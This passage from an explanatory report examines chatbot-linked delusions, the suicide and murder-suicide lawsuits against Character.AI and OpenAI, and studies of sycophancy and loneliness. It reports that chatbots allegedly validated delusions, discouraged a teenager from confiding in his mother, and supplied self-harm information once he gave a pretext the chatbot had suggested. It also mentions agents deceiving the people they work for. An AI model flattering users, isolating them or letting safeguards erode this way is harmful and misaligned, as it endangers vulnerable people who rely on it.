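Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Their sample is small and limited to people willing and able to report harm. They had no official diagnoses or records of how participants' health changed, and the logs often omit part of a person's history with the chatbot. They add that their codes cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones. One participant also supplied nearly a third of all the messages, so the totals partly reflect that person's conversations. Because some participants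 had already told their stories to the press, the study is not entirely independent confirmation of the famous cases. It does add a record of what the chatbots wrote, which interviews alone cannot supply.

### How a feedback loop could work

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) offers the leading clinical explanation. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Senior author Matthew Nour and a co-author have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. Nour also works for Microsoft AI, and two other authors work for Google DeepMind.

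In their account, a user voices a suspicion or a grand idea, and the chatbot endorses it because training on human ratings has made it agreeable. The endorsement is fluent and confident and seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider, so the user becomes more convinced and states the belief more strongly. That stronger statement shapes the next reply, because the model receives the whole conversation at every turn. A friend might get tired of the subject or object to it, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can start again.

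Dohnány and colleagues expect the feedback loop between user and chatbot to be strongest in people who are already vulnerable. People with psychosis often become confident in a belief on little evidence. Loneliness encourages longer conversations. People with social anxiety may prefer a companion that never rejects them, which leaves them fewer chances to check their beliefs with other people.

To show that the loop is possible, the researchers had one copy of the small model GPT-4o-mini play the chatbot and another play the user, an employee whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The researchers recognize that this is weak evidence about people, because the users were simulated. Some of the chatbots also had instructions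 to reinforce paranoia. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the loop is.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real conversations, using what appears to be the same set of 19 logs. They marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones from either speaker more likely. This influence fades with each turn, but it builds up if new delusional messages arrive before it has faded.

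They then compared this two-way model with one in which the chatbot only echoes the user and has no influence on them. The two-way model fitted the logs far better. A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in under half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started smaller but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns.

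The biggest accumulated influence, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the same odds for the user's next message by about half. This makes sense, since the model's earlier messages are part of the input for each new one. The result also suggests that making chatbots less flattering may not be enough, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion can keep it going by staying consistent with what it has already written.

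The order of events does not prove what caused a delusion. Sleeping less each week, for instance, could have driven both a user's conversation with the chatbot and the delusion. An experiment would settle this, but Mehta and colleagues rule one out because deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

Newspapers often call these episodes "AI psychosis", but the DSM, American psychiatry's standard manual, has no such category. Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without diagnosing anyone. Even that term may be too strong for some cases. The DSM defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence, and Brooks gave up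 his theory within about an hour of hearing a clear case against it.

Delusions about technology also predate chatbots. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires. Unlike the machine they imagined, a chatbot can respond to what a user says.

Psychiatrists have published little so far. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues published "You're Not Crazy", a case report on one patient with what they described as new-onset psychosis associated with AI. Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. Case notes include a clinician's assessment, which chat logs lack, but they record what patients said about their chatbots rather than what the chatbots wrote.

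## What do the lawsuits over suicides and killings show?

Lawsuits over deaths have made more of these conversations public. A complaint, however, is one side's account, and its lawyers choose which messages to quote. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. A settlement ends a case without a finding about what happened. Of the three cases that have drawn particular attention, two concern teenagers who died by suicide, and the third concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself.

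### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for exchanging messages with chatbots, called Characters, that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, after leaving Google. They had developed a chatbot model there that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) recounts her allegations and takes them as true for the purposes of the ruling.

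Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to Characters based on the television series Game of Thrones. Over the following months he spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the Characters and could not go a single day without it. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the Character and died by suicide.

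Garcia's complaint quotes some of the logs. In one conversation, Sewell said the world was cruel and that he would keep living so he could get back to the Character. It asked him to "stay faithful to me" and to ignore the romantic interest of other women. In the last exchange, he promised to come home to it, and it urged him to do so as soon as possible.

Garcia holds the company responsible for replies like these. The last messages never mention death, and a model continuing a love story could easily produce them without "home" referring to death. But she also cites earlier remarks by Characters about suicide. The order of events fits her belief that the app caused her son's decline, but it would also fit if he was already struggling and turned to the app more as he got worse. A court would have had to weigh these explanations at trial.

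### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots write. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, they argued that courts had repeatedly dismissed claims blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. They also argued that Character.AI's users had a right to receive the chatbots' words, and that the changes Garcia wanted the court to order would interfere with that right.

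Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But she wrote that the company had failed to say why "words strung together by an LLM", a large language model, were speech. It had compared its Characters to the people in video games. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and Conway replied that the company had to explain what made its chatbots' output expressive.

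Conway looked to a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media sites moderate posts. In that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an owner's decision to exclude a message is expressive, even when an algorithm carries it out. Barrett was less sure about a site that lets a language model decide which posts are hateful, because then perhaps no person has chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this second example and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

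That wording left the question open, so she could have revisited it with more evidence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech organization FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism has some merit, because a role-playing Character offers dialogue and plot, as a game does. But a game's writers choose its lines, while nobody at Character Technologies chose the messages that Sewell received.

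Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can have to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. Courts usually refuse to apply this rule to ideas, words or images. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft taxi app as a product in a case about a driver allegedly distracted by the app, because the complaint concerned the app's design, not any idea it expressed.

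Conway divided Garcia's claims in the same way, treating the app as a product to the extent that they arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The claimed defects included the lack of age checks and ways to report problems, the Characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

The distinction is hard to maintain when the alleged harm comes through words. Conway connected the two by saying the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". At trial, Garcia would have had to prove this for each defect. An age check, for instance, would not have kept a 14-year-old off an app rated 12-plus, but it could have let the company give him a more restricted version.

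Conway let most of the other claims proceed, including one that Google had aided and abetted the harm. She held that Character Technologies had a duty to take precautions because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. But she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact and all of Sewell's contact with the Characters had been through his phone and other devices. The conduct had also targeted him rather than his mother.

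Garcia settled with the companies in January 2026, before any trial, so no court decided whether Character.AI caused or contributed to Sewell's death. The ruling is still important because it was one of the first to let such a case go forward, but other courts do not have to follow it.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Their case includes far more of the underlying conversation. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, a later version by their law firm, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry and chemistry. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely, anxious and emotionally numb, and by March 2025 he was telling it about attempts to end his life. He died on 11 April, aged 16.

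Several messages in the complaint discouraged him from relying on other people. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". After he had a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In April, when he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it offered to help him write them a letter.

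The Raines also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide and advice on hiding an injury. At one point it resisted answering a question and offered crisis resources, but it answered once he gave a harmless reason for asking. ChatGPT had suggested that kind of reason shortly before. These exchanges look worse for OpenAI than the ones in which ChatGPT was merely too sympathetic, because OpenAI's own rules prohibited the model from enabling self-harm.

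According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times over the whole period and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Many news reports repeated this contrast, but it is less telling than it looks, because ChatGPT tends to write longer messages than its users do, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline would probably add to its total.

The results from OpenAI's moderation software are more important. The software estimates how likely a message is to contain harmful content, and the Raines say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day. If the figures are right, the software flagged Adam's conversations for months, but OpenAI never stopped one.

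OpenAI's moderation software gave an image that Adam uploaded on the night he died a score of 0% for self-harm, although ChatGPT's replies soon referred to what he was planning. The family cites this as a failure of a system that had months of context, but it also weakens their broader claim that OpenAI's systems detected the crisis throughout. Software that scores each item separately can miss what is obvious from the whole conversation, and the moderation software apparently did not use the conversation that was available to the chatbot.

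The family's lawyers acknowledge in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes pointed Adam towards help. When he wrote in March that he intended to die that night, ChatGPT answered each message with what they call "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement". Fortune (2025), summarizing the original complaint, reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

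### The rules behind ChatGPT's replies

The Raines blame changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models. In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed the model to give users in distress room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources where applicable. It also stated that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and left self-harm off the list of disallowed content, putting it instead in a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

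The family's lawyers describe this as the removal of a ban on discussing suicide at all. But the old rule, as they reproduce it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which may not have included a user describing his own despair. Refusing to answer such a user could also do harm. The lawyers' objection to the instruction never to quit is more convincing. That instruction required the model to continue even when its replies had become dangerous, while another rule barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

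They also point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing is weak evidence that the new rules caused the increase, because his condition was getting worse over the same months and that alone could have led him to write more.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but much later give an answer that went against its safeguards. The evidence for this weakness therefore does not depend on the family's account, but OpenAI was describing a general problem and did not say that it had occurred in Adam's case.

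Test results are consistent with the admission. The complaint cites OpenAI's published figures, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when the test used single questions. It scored 73.5% on a test with conversations of several turns. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, so it may not describe exactly the version he used. But the gap suggests that the earlier test checked the easiest situation, since people in a crisis rarely ask just one question.

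### How OpenAI has defended itself

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chat history showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

That number and the family's figures can both be correct. With a hundred referrals over thousands of messages, many replies could have offered no help, and a reply can recommend a hotline and still do damage. To judge the effect of the referrals, a jury would need to know when they came and what followed them. OpenAI said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check.

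OpenAI also argued that Adam was at risk before he used ChatGPT. He had told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years, and the family's complaint quotes him saying they began when he was about 11. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. In the complaint, he also describes trying to let his mother notice an injury.

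These facts make it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT, but the company could still be liable. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have more than one such factor. A boy who had been vulnerable for years might have been among the users most affected by bad replies. Statistical evidence on how often chatbots make such a difference is separate from the evidence about his case.

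OpenAI's argument about misuse is weaker. According to PC Gamer, the company claimed that Adam's harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its usage policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But such conversations were hardly unforeseeable, since OpenAI's Model Spec contained instructions for handling them. Breaking the terms of use might still matter legally, but a rule against seeking help with self-harm does little to protect a suicidal teenager.

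1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports two more defences. OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release. The difference between the single-question and longer tests is relevant to that claim. OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that has largely protected internet platforms from lawsuits over what other people post on them. The messages at issue came from OpenAI's own model, so the company would have to persuade a court that the law covers them too.

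### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. In December Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Fortune reported that the estate alleges ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) names First County Bank, the estate's executor, as the plaintiff and lists Altman and unnamed employees and investors among the defendants.

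Soelberg's estate filed a separate lawsuit in federal court later that month. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the suit's allegations. ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and that he had uncovered a plot to simulate an alien invasion. Later it allegedly told him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had already tried to kill him.

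The messages follow the same course as the delusional spirals of Torres and Brooks, except that Soelberg's belief centred on a particular person. If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot gave him a reason to fear his mother, whereas Torres's chatbot told him to cut off his family.

Both estates say that ChatGPT was a cause of the deaths, but Soelberg's estate concedes that he was "more than ready to believe" the delusional world it says ChatGPT built. He had been through a divorce in 2018 and struggled with alcohol, and The Independent mentions a history of mental health problems. In the same complaint, the estate claims that the killing would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. Both statements can be true, since a person may be ready to believe something and still need it confirmed. The "but for" claim will be much harder to prove, because it requires showing what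 a man with existing delusions would have done without the chatbot.

Jay Edelson, whose firm represents both Adams's estate and the Raines, told The Independent that this was the first lawsuit over the risks OpenAI posed to the public and not only to its users. When a user is harmed, OpenAI can argue that the user ignored advice or broke its terms, but Adams had no part in the conversations and no opportunity to end them. In her case, the company can argue instead that it owed her no duty or that her son's decision to kill was his own.

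OpenAI has already made a similar argument in a federal lawsuit in Florida, in which a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Whether the same argument would succeed in Adams's case may depend on how clearly her son's messages showed that she was in danger.

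In the Soelberg case, a court has so far ruled that both lawsuits may proceed. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, reasoning that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions and harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's. The ruling does not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

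### From a few cases to dozens

By early 2026 California courts had enough of these lawsuits to handle them together. In November 2025 lawyers for seven plaintiffs had asked to combine their cases with the Raines'. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that five of these eight cases concerned deaths, including those of two minors. The other three came from living plaintiffs, including Allan Brooks.

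Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination on 3 February 2026. Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and shared legal questions for all the cases without requiring them to be tried together. OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers 12 cases, including four added late, one of them over Adams's death. Murphy paused all 12 until a judge took over the combined proceeding, JCCP 5431.

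The number of cases does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. To have the cases coordinated, the lawyers had to show that they were alike, and their request exaggerates the likeness in places. It describes all eight in nearly the same way, saying that each person suffered from "AI-related delusional disorder". That fits Brooks, but the messages in the Raines' complaint show a boy who was in despair but had not lost touch with reality. The request also repeats, almost word for word, the Raines' list of ChatGPT's dangerous features. This is because Tech Justice Law Project, which published *Case Update*, is one of the organizations behind the request and had also helped to prepare the Raines' original complaint.

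Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the litigation had grown to 33 coordinated cases by 1 December, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families say, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the families cannot use strict liability and would have to rely on claims such as negligence. Judge Conway's decision about Character.AI may influence the outcome, but she was applying Florida law.

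The newest case in that report concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted and romanticized the deaths of ancient thinkers. Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from the product. If the allegations are accurate, the problem did not end with GPT-4o, the model blamed in most of the earlier lawsuits.

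State governments have also sued. Florida's attorney general filed a complaint in June 2026, partly under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states used the same outside lawyers and that long passages in their complaints are identical.

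These suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over misleading safety claims usually has an easier task than a bereaved family, because it can win by showing that the claims were deceptive, without proving what caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore be little evidence of what caused the deaths of Adam Raine or Suzanne Adams.

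### Which features the plaintiffs blame

The three main cases involve two companies. The plaintiffs in each case describe the chatbot's faults in their own terms, but the following allegations are closely similar.

| Alleged fault | Setzer | Raine | Soelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The Character returned his declarations of love | ChatGPT told him that his bleak outlook made sense | ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy |
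| Human-like persona | Characters appeared to type, wrote "Uhm" and often claimed to be real people | ChatGPT expressed empathy and promised always to be there | ChatGPT told him that his love had given it a soul |
| Distance from other people | The Character asked him to be faithful to it | ChatGPT advised him not to confide in his mother | ChatGPT portrayed his friends and mother as enemies |
| Weak response to a crisis | The app had no way to report problems | ChatGPT suggested help and then continued the conversation | ChatGPT did not refuse to discuss his delusions |

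The last entry comes from The Blaze, which also quotes the Adams estate's claim that ChatGPT "fostered his emotional dependence". The table shows what the plaintiffs say and quote, and evidence at a trial could change that account. The Raine complaint reproduces the messages in the two entries about other people and about crises at some length, so it is hard to dispute that ChatGPT wrote them, but the excerpts don't establish whether they were typical of Raine's conversations.

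The Raines also say that ChatGPT stored details about Adam's values, tastes and beliefs in its memory, built up what amounted to a psychiatric profile, and used it to write replies that appealed to him. Its memory also recorded that he was 16 and that he had called it his "primary lifeline". In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) likewise criticized chatbots for gathering psychiatric profiles of children. Memory could have been a safeguard, since any competent listener would have seen from the stored facts that Adam was in danger. The Raines object that OpenAI used it to make replies more personal instead of more careful.

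They attribute all these features to a wish to keep people using ChatGPT. Their evidence includes the many replies that ended with an offer to continue talking. Altman denied such a motive in October 2025, when he wrote that a friendlier version of ChatGPT was coming, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". The messages alone cannot show what OpenAI wanted, because a company can produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations without intending to, for instance by training it to give replies that users like.

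In all three cases, Sewell, Adam and Soelberg read messages and then acted themselves. Actions through tools are not the core complaint, and the plaintiffs do not claim that Character.AI or ChatGPT sent an email, spent money or operated a device to bring about a death. By contrast, the states' October suits describe both harms to people who chatted with ChatGPT and "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive the people they work for. They cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

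The Raines object partly to what ChatGPT did not do. They argue that a reasonable system would have ended the discussion and alerted the authorities, and they criticize OpenAI's later parental controls for not warning parents when a child talks about suicide. A chatbot that could alert the authorities or parents by itself could take more kinds of action than the one Adam used.

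## How much of the harm did the chatbots cause?

A chatbot caused someone's harm if the person would have been better off with an alternative, such as no chatbot or a less agreeable one. The answer can depend on which alternative is considered. A lonely man might do better with a flattering chatbot than with nobody to talk to, and better still with a chatbot that sometimes told him he was wrong. The comparison with no chatbot matters for deciding whether vulnerable people should use these products, while the comparison with a less agreeable one matters for deciding how companies should train them.

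Nobody can observe what would have happened to Adam Raine or Allan Brooks in either alternative, so researchers can only compare groups. If they randomly assign people to chatbots, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbot. Without random assignment, they have to rule out other explanations for the difference.

### Explanations that leave the chatbot out

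Some users were already ill. If their illness explains all the harm, most of the people harmed had symptoms before they used a chatbot and would have got worse at about the same rate without one. A man who believes ChatGPT is conscious might otherwise have had a delusion about some other machine, as Viktor Tausk's patients did in 1919.

Distressed people may also seek out chatbots. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI could make people depressed, or depressed people could use more AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people wanted company or an escape.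 If the link between chatbots and distress exists only because distressed people use them more, it should disappear when people are randomly assigned to use chatbots or not.

Coincidence is a serious possibility because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). At roughly the worldwide rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. But a serious effect could go unnoticed among so many deaths. If ChatGPT raised the rate to 10 per 100,000, it would cause 8,000 extra deaths a year, yet nine in ten of the suicides among its users would still have happened without it.

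It is also hard to believe that the harm was pure coincidence when a chatbot had named a user's mother as his enemy or told a boy not to confide in his mother. Even so, those messages may not have changed the outcome.

Selective reporting affects which cases become known. Journalists write about deaths and spectacular delusions, and seldom about users whom a chatbot talked out of a bad idea. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found that reporters described suicidal thoughts and behaviour more often than any other outcome. It cautions that accounts of users' dependence came from journalists and relatives, not from clinical measures. If selective reporting explains the apparent wave of cases, their number should follow publicity more closely than it follows chatbot use. Even then, transcripts would still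 be evidence of what a chatbot said in individual cases.

All of these explanations could be partly true while chatbots also do harm. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is depressed and then become more depressed because of its replies.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) is the source of the most widely quoted numbers. It estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

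OpenAI warned that these estimates could change substantially, because rare conditions are hard to measure. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among a million people, the test would flag 100 who have the condition and about 1,000 who do not. OpenAI accepted some false positives so that its software would miss fewer real cases, but the software will still have missed users who hid their distress.

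Even perfect figures for users could not show what ChatGPT caused without a comparison group, and OpenAI published no figure for non-users. Suppose exactly 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If 0.05% of similar people who do not use ChatGPT do too, ChatGPT might account for the remaining 0.02%, or 160,000 people. If the figure for non-users is also 0.07%, ChatGPT accounts for none of these cases. If it is 0.10%, ChatGPT may be protecting people.

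OpenAI could compare users of more and less agreeable chatbots more easily than anyone else, by counting signs of crisis in each group of its A/B tests. In October, it instead reported how the models behaved. Clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those results suggest that a safer chatbot was possible, but they don't show how many users it would have kept from harm.

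### Experiments on flattering advice

Researchers have studied milder effects experimentally. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models approve of users' actions. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

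The team then tested how such approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

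| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are large for so little text, though they were smallest when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

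The experiments assigned replies at random, so prior illness and self-selection cannot explain the differences. But they had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them surer. The ratings also came right after the conversation, and the disputes were minor.

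Labelling a reply as human or AI made no significant difference to its effect on people's judgement. A flattering friend might therefore do as much harm as a flattering chatbot, and how much better off a user would be without the chatbot depends partly on whom they would ask instead. However, chatbots approve more often than most friends do and are available at any hour.

The effects remained after controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. That is reasonable for judgements about a quarrel, but the experiments did not test whether almost anyone could become delusional. Flattery can also affect factual beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident but no closer to the truth.

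### Daily use, loneliness and dependence

Participants in the advice experiments preferred the chatbots that flattered them. They rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. An intention to return is much weaker than dependence, which takes longer to develop.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 981 adults for four weeks who agreed to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

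The assigned chatbot modes and conversation topics had small effects. At a given amount of daily use, people who talked to the expressive voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed (regression coefficient −0.11). People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than people who chose their topics freely.

Newspapers paid more attention to another result, that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the study did not randomly assign how long people talked. The analysis adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all participants, but every group used a chatbot, so the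 researchers could not rule out another cause, such as the season.

The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, far less than the hours Brooks spent.

A later trial supplied the missing comparison by taking AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and software on the participants' computers blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A drop of that size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person.

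Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 participants answered that survey. Giving up AI did not significantly affect people's emotional state or wider well-being. Participants knew whether they had given it up, so some may have reported the improvement they expected.

Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. Zhao and colleagues therefore mostly measured what people lose by asking a machine instead of a person, which they could lose even if the machine never flattered anyone.

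People who use chatbots for company may be affected differently. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrects for this, but the correction relies on assumptions about the people who dropped out. Participants also chose how much they used the chatbots, so other differences between them could explain the link.

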